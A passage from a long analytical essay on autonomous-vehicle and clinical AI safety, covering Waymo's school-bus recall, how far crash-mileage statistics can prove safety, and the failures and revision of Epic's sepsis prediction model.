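On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential.

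The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The defective software was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA had data from almost a year of later driving. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to fewer than four. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely after the fix.

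The query suggests that the public knows about only some of the incidents. If NHTSA counted the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the original defect, at least 13 incidents must have happened after the fix, but Austin had publicised only a few from that period.

Waymo told reporters in November that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is encouraging because the period includes the start of a new school year in a city where every school bus had a camera. But schools were closed for part of that period, and the lack of citations is weaker evidence about places where a violation is discovered only if a bystander films it.

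Waymo also said at the time of the recall that its updates had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Testing that claim requires knowing how many violations Waymo's cars and human drivers each commit per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many such encounters each car has had.

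Koopman instead makes a rough comparison of violations per car. Waymo's 200 or so cars in Austin had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 cars with human drivers. This overstates the difference because robotaxis drive much more. NHTSA's early figures of two million miles a week and 2,000 cars work out to 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would leave Waymo's violation rate at about three times the human rate. The 24 violations also include many from before the fix, so the comparison can't refute a claim about the updated cars.

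### Whether Waymo should have kept driving

In November 2025 the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to work. It could have done this without a daily shutdown, for example by routing cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times, or by having them treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second measure would have worked whether the software missed the lights or an agent misjudged them, as long as the car recognised the bus, but some cars would have waited needlessly behind empty buses.

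The main argument against a pause is that, according to Waymo's figures, its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. A reader of Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* asked whether a few rare weaknesses might be worth accepting if the cars save lives overall. A pause of eight hours a day would have put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who illegally pass Austin's school buses about 7,000 times a year. This is a reasonable objection to the district's demand, but it hardly applies to rerouting or extra waiting, which would have kept the robotaxis running.

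Human drivers also seem to learn from being caught. About 98 percent of those ticketed in Austin that semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a violation by one car was evidence about the whole fleet.

Waymo was more cautious with a later defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, and began lifting the restriction only after it had started installing new software.

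In late November 2025 Waymo could reasonably defend its refusal to pause, since it had just finished installing a fix and had some reason to think it would work. The incident on 1 December undercut that defence. Waymo then knew that a car with the fix could still pass a loading bus, and it had ways to reduce the risk while it looked for the cause.

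## Waymo's crash record and what mileage can prove

Waymo's best answer to complaints about school buses is its crash record. If its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road puts people at greater risk, whether or not Waymo's engineers can explain every failure. This is the most serious objection to the duty to understand failures. People who raise it want fewer injuries, as the duty's defenders do, but think a good enough crash record makes understanding the failures unnecessary.

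### The case for relying on the record

People already trust many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works. Examiners can't inspect a new driver's brain, so states license people after a short test and then watch their records. On this view, asking more of software is a double standard that leads to deaths. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths a year. Smart Cities Dive reported that Adkins wants the cars judged on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video".

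The harm from delay can also be estimated. In March 2026 Waymo calculated that its cars, then driving over four million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a one-year pause would have led to about 45 more of these crashes if average human drivers had covered the same miles instead.

The argument may hold even for a system that is only slightly better than people. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, which found that releasing automated cars when they are marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Suppose that human drivers in some region kill 1,000 people a year, and that automated cars would kill 900 if they replaced all of those drivers today. If a developer needs ten years to reduce that number to 200, waiting would lead to 100 more deaths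 a year, or 1,000 in all. Early release saves more lives if experience on the road speeds up the improvement, and fewer if an early disaster turns the public against the technology.

A weaker version of the objection relies on the claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes, so removing the driver would remove nearly all of them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock made a similar claim, that human errors cause "more than 90 percent" of crashes. NHTSA, the source of the 94 percent figure, had warned against reading it that way. Even if those crashes were entirely the driver's fault, an automated car could avoid them all and still cause new ones. Kalra and Paddock were more careful about alcohol, distraction and fatigue, noting that a crash may involve one of these without being strictly caused by it. They also noted that automated cars could bring serious new risks.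 The case for Waymo no longer depends on the 94 percent figure, because Waymo's crashes can be counted.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the crash and mileage data behind its comparison so that other researchers can check it. The most important independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. The paper covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

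| Source | Outcome | Fewer than human drivers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes a reasonable person would report to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

Waymo shows its ranges only in charts, so those in the table are recalculated from its published totals. They treat the human crash rate as known exactly, which means they cover the effect of chance on Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison. The range for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

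Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They left out freeways and kept only passenger vehicles. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense districts. For crashes with any injury, they also corrected for the 32 percent that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. They counted injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of fault.

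The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because counting crashes would understate how often human drivers crash. If two human-driven cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with the first figure would make a robotaxi that also crashed once in 100 miles look twice as bad as the human drivers.

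Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often leave much worse damage unreported. To make the two records more comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars met that standard or might have.

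Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on which of the 372 incidents are counted. The researchers left out 308, which gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4. But for the two rates to be equal, they would have had to wrongly exclude 139 of the 308. This is unlikely, especially as they counted every doubtful case against Waymo.

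Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

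### How much the choice of benchmark matters

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated only 1.27 across the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to crowded districts. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but only 47 percent below the lower human rate. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because its cars do drive in the crowded districts and its count includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police. But it shows that the size of the reduction is much less certain than the ranges in the table suggest.

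About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the cars drive no better. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes with airbag deployments was lower by about as much.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but "an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a system safe, though they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. A robotaxi often replaces a ride with a paid driver, who may be better or worse than average.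 Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a comparison with paid drivers across a wide range of crashes.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued in January that the question was open and that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The IIHS study, published six months later, makes it hard to maintain that the question is open for Waymo's injury crashes in the cities it covered, though that position is still reasonable for deaths. There may well be many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, but cities can build safer roads and allow robotaxis at the same time.

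The study is also relevant to Missy Cummings's claim in 2023 that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The uncertainty range runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often, so there may be no real difference, but a doubling is very unlikely. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times.

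This work is not fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and nearly all the incident descriptions they read were partly redacted. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who wants policymakers to plan for many more automated cars, also wants independent checks of the data, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

### How many miles prove how much

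Deaths are so rare that a safe-looking record may be luck. Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of *R* per mile. The chance of no death in one mile is 1 − *R*, and the chance of none in *n* miles is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is below *R*, the developer needs enough miles without a death that a car with rate *R* would match the record with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

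*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the figure Kalra and Paddock used. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the paper's 2022 figure of 1.34, about 224 million miles would be enough.

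Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before releasing them. Waymo now drives that far in about 16 months, but with paying passengers on public streets, so the public has already taken the risk by the time the record can be used to measure it.

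The 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance the formula requires, but the formula works only if nobody has died. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo may not be to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault for human drivers must also ignore it for robotaxis. Dallas is not one of the five cities in Waymo's comparison. For those cities, Waymo reports deaths only in combination with serious injuries.

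When deaths have occurred, the calculation has to ask how likely a car with rate *R* would be to have that many deaths or fewer. If *k* people have died, *n* must satisfy

e^(−*Rn*) × [1 + *Rn* + (*Rn*)²/2! + … + (*Rn*)ᵏ/*k*!] = 1 − *C*

For the 2013 death rate and 95 percent confidence, this gives:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
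| 3 | 711 million |

A local benchmark is more favourable to Waymo. Human-driven vehicles in the IIHS study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any cases for which Waymo could not get a police report. The record is already enough to show, at 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers only if no more than one of the three was fatal. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to establish a difference in deaths.

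### Why a small improvement is hard to prove

A developer may want to know in advance how far it must drive to have a good chance of proving an improvement. If *R*₀ is the human rate and *R*₁ the automated car's true rate, Kalra and Paddock use

*n* = *R*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*R*₀ − *R*₁)]²

The two constants correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance that the test will detect a real improvement. The formula squares the gap between the rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required distance. A car that causes 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement. For 10 percent fewer deaths, the formula gives about 51 billion miles, and for 5 percent fewer, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion.

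A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. If Waymo's cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths, the expected number is too small for the formula's approximation to be accurate, but the previous table can be used instead. In 578 million miles, such cars would cause 1.3 deaths on average, with an 87 percent chance of causing no more than two. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

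This is a problem for the argument for early deployment, which is that cars should be released even if they are only marginally safer than human drivers. No developer could drive enough miles to learn from deaths alone whether its cars are marginally safer or marginally more dangerous. It would need other evidence, such as simulations, closed-track tests and an analysis of how the cars fail. A driving record can replace that evidence only if the system is already much safer than human drivers and has driven a very long way.

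### A failure confined to one manoeuvre

A rare failure has little effect on an average. Waymo's cars have been in about 183 crashes with a reported injury, where human drivers would have been in about 1,024. If the school-bus defect had led to ten more crashes, each injuring a child, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82 percent to 81 percent.

The violations don't appear in the record, because they injured nobody. Waymo's comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to it. The police data on human drivers leave out the same kind of crash, so the comparison is fair, but the total misses some of the harm a car can cause, such as blocking fire engines.

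To test a single manoeuvre, we have to apply the formula to encounters instead of miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If we assume, for illustration, that a car meets a loading bus once every 5,000 miles, that is 15 million miles. Showing that it hits a child in fewer than one in a million encounters would take 15 billion miles. An engineer who knows the car can misread a bus's signals could learn more by testing it with seven buses in a parking lot for an afternoon.

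Waymo's own breakdown by crash type shows some of its weaker areas. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, from an expected 404 to 15. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48 percent, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, a type that falls faster than the total shrinks as a share of crashes, so a growing share can still mean fewer crashes. But the breakdown has only 11 types, with no separate type for crashes involving a loading school bus.

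### Past software and familiar streets

Waymo's comparison pools the miles that every version of its software has driven without a human driver. The company defends this by noting that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them would weaken the statistics. Both points are correct, but a passenger rides with a single version, whose crash rate may differ from the pooled rate. The comparison with aspirin fails here because a drug company sells the same pill it tested, whereas Waymo keeps updating its software.

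Mileage can still reveal a bad update if the effect is large and common. At its current pace, Waymo drives about 52 million miles in three months and would expect roughly 35 injury crashes. An update that doubled that number would stand out, but one that added three or four crashes would not. The version with the school-bus defect was in wide use for about two months, or perhaps 17 million miles. Waymo would normally expect about 11 injury crashes over that distance, so a few more would have looked like chance.

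The formulas also assume that crashes happen independently. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every Waymo car runs much the same software, so an unusual event can affect hundreds of them on the same day. The San Francisco power outage in December 2025 had this effect, though it didn't cause a disaster. Years of ordinary driving provide little evidence about failures that only such an event would trigger.

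Waymo's results also come from streets with little snow, and they exclude freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to cities Waymo enters later. Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to its analysis in June, shows how slowly evidence accumulates in a new city. By the end of that month, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, which its website lists as a 100 percent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so cars no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15 percent chance of having none. Until Waymo has driven more in Atlanta, confidence in its safety there has to come from knowing how the city's streets differ from Phoenix's and whether those differences affect the software.

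### Who gets hurt

Total injuries can fall while the risk to one group rises. If automated cars cut injuries to vehicle occupants from 900 to 100 but raised injuries to cyclists from 50 to 100, the total would fall by almost 80 percent while cycling became twice as dangerous. Cyclists would have reason to object, since they would bear a new risk for other people's benefit.

So far there is little sign of this at Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 19 percent more crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and its uncertainty range runs from 62 percent fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's figures, which cover far more driving, show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an estimated 65 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists.

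These groups are still broad. Pedestrians include children, wheelchair users and people working in the road, and a car could be worse at recognising some of them than others. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Neither this crash nor the pedestrian total shows whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers around children. Finding out requires a test of how the cars respond to children, which Waymo can run without waiting for more crashes.

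### What the record justifies

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on city streets where both drive. For the two rates to be equal, Waymo's benchmark would have to be more than five times too high, and both the IIHS study and the insurance claims would have to be wrong in the same direction. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It would be a mistake to ban the cars until engineers can explain everything the software does.

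Comparing Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers helps decide only whether to have robotaxis at all. Once Waymo knows of a defect, it can usually repair the car or restrict what it does, so the relevant comparison is with the same car after that change. A robotaxi that stops for school buses would keep nearly all the benefit in Waymo's statistics and remove a danger to children. The crash record matters more when the only remedy is to stop the service, but someone still has to understand the failure well enough to know whether a smaller restriction would work.

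Waymo does not treat its crash record as a substitute for this work. It says it decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, by examining hazards and test results, and that the crash comparison is not meant to establish this. The objection is even weaker for other robotaxi companies, which publish little or nothing about how far their cars have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

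## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

The Epic sepsis model estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis. US hospitals adopted it without evidence comparable to the data Waymo publishes, which is enough for outsiders to compare its cars with human drivers. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Patients do better when doctors treat it early, but early signs such as a fast heart rate also occur in many other illnesses.

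Epic Systems released its sepsis prediction model in 2018 as part of its electronic health records. The model gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes from the patient's record. When a score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert prompts doctors or nurses to consider treating the patient for sepsis. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using the model in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that the researchers who ran the first independent test of the model blamed its spread on loose federal rules and on how easily hospitals could add it to their records.

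### The first independent test

External validation means testing a model on patients whose data its developer did not use. In June 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published in JAMA Internal Medicine what it described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. The team examined about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

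The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Michigan Medicine had set its threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. For every 1,000 hospitalisations, the results work out as follows:

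| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Doctors also recognise sepsis without an alert, so the missed patients did not necessarily go untreated. A physician told MedCity News (2021) that one patient with lung disease set off false alerts two or three times a day because of breathlessness and a rapid heart rate, and that the nurses worried they were failing the patient.

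Clinicians who see many false alerts tend to stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Its cause is the opposite of what makes Autopilot's drivers complacent, but it weakens the human safeguard in much the same way. Doctors ignored the sepsis alerts or hospitals switched them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

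According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. It could not have raised the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert could have helped them. But the model issued alerts in about 7,000 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183 they found.

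### A model that learned from doctors' suspicions

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic had labelled its training data. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis and cannot learn from cases they missed. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. The company had used a different definition of sepsis, which he considered less useful to hospitals and patients.

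The model's inputs also included antibiotics. A patient who has just received antibiotics for suspected sepsis is more likely to have it, but the doctor who ordered them already suspects it. This is label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information that exists only because somebody has already begun to identify the outcome. Leakage makes a model look accurate in tests on old records without making it useful to doctors treating patients.

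*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine by calculating the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
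| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. The model's predictions before those orders were no better than chance.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because early prediction is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model over the same interval. A good part of the decline therefore probably reflects how little information the record contains early on. The result is equally disappointing for a hospital hoping to treat patients sooner, whatever the cause.

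Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients, according to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. In the most favourable study, the odds of dying from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced the alerts than before. But that study relied on billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody receives better care.

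### Shortcuts and unfamiliar patients

Label leakage is closely related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, as the classifier that used snow to identify bears did. Medical imaging has a well-documented case from 2018, when researchers led by John Zech trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two institutions. About 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health.

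The network could therefore do well by identifying where an X-ray came from. The researchers found that a network could do this from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the pneumonia detector had an AUROC of 0.93, but rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher-risk, without looking at the lungs, would have reached 0.86. On X-rays from Indiana University, where that shortcut was useless, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.82. Testing only at the first two institutions would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works there.

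Distribution shift can also make a model less accurate in a new hospital. Epic developed its model with data from three health-care organisations. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

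### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that changed the model's inputs and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. These changes address the main weaknesses critics identified, which suggests that Epic took the criticism more seriously than its public replies implied.

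Wong also led the largest evaluation of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had trained the model on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, in the Boston area, to test the version without local training.

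The figures below use similar definitions of sepsis, and thresholds at which the model catches about 60 percent of cases.

| Study | Local training | AUROC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the old one had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's accuracy fell only slightly when they counted just the scores from before clinicians acted, so Epic seems to have fixed most of the leakage. Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, except that the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted just the scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a common check for sepsis, although a measure of precision improved.

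Most alerts are still false, even where the model is most accurate, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the new version had its best AUROC, about 18 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. The model caught about 11 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the other 982, or roughly 39 people, which is between three and four false alerts for every correct one.

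These figures count each patient once, but clinicians see alerts throughout a stay. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. Measured this way, the AUROC was 0.62 and the model produced 24 false alerts for every correct one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the number clinicians see. But when the researchers simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct warnings. Muting might do less harm at a hospital that had trained the model on its own patients.

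The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time, who made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases depending on the health system. The AUROCs therefore don't measure how well the model works for these patients. But Epic identified when the model fails and told its customers, so a hospital can arrange faster blood tests or watch new arrivals more closely.

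Even the new definition of sepsis may mark onset too late to be a good prediction target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition. A warning three hours before that point could therefore arrive four hours after many doctors would have acted. Doctors are often slower in practice than in a survey, and Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians responded.

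### Whether alerts save lives

None of these accuracy studies shows whether patients live longer. More encouraging evidence comes from a different Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a patient's condition is about to worsen for any reason. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent the model's alerts directly to rapid response teams, the specialists who come to the bedside in an emergency. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that mortality fell by 18 percent.

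*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the drop in mortality. The rapid response teams also responded to more patients after the change. If the benefit is real, much of it may come from sending the alert to people whose job is to answer it. A vendor that tests only its model's predictions would not learn this, because the result depends on what each hospital does with them.

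### Whether Epic or the hospitals should have found the failure

Epic was in the best position to find the label leakage because it had chosen the labels and the inputs. Before release, it could have tested how well the model predicted sepsis using only information from before a clinician's first order. Kamran and colleagues ran this test with little more than the times of those orders, and Epic could have run it without foreseeing anything about a particular hospital.

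Hospitals were better placed to find out whether the model worked for their own patients. Epic said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula, inputs and accuracy measurements. But the formula is not enough to work out how many sepsis cases the model will miss on a cancer ward. That requires comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

That comparison takes far less data than measuring the safety of a robotaxi. To estimate the share of sepsis cases the model catches to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a hospital needs about

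1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.1² ≈ 85 cases

Michigan Medicine had that many in less than two weeks. A small hospital might need several months, but in the meantime it could record the model's scores without showing them to staff, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts later did with the new version. Hospitals could therefore have found a failure this large fairly cheaply if they had employed someone to look for it.

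Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to support data scientists who can do this testing. It also warned that hospitals may be unable to check more complex models, which would shift more of the responsibility to developers. The second version of Epic's model is more complex than the first, and hospitals also have to train it.

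It seems fair to expect Epic to find the failures built into the model's design and each hospital to find those that come from its own patients and procedures. This division works badly for hospitals without data scientists, so a vendor that sells to them should either test the model at each hospital itself or make that test part of installation.

Epic still has a duty to customers who have not upgraded. In August 2025 the new version was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Hospitals have to retrain and test the new model before they switch, which may justify some delay. But three years after releasing a better version, Epic should at least be telling customers on the original plainly how much worse it performs.

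### What FDA asks of developers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, did not review Epic's original model before its release. Under a 2016 law, some software that helps clinicians make decisions does not count as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support rather than replace a clinician's judgement, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

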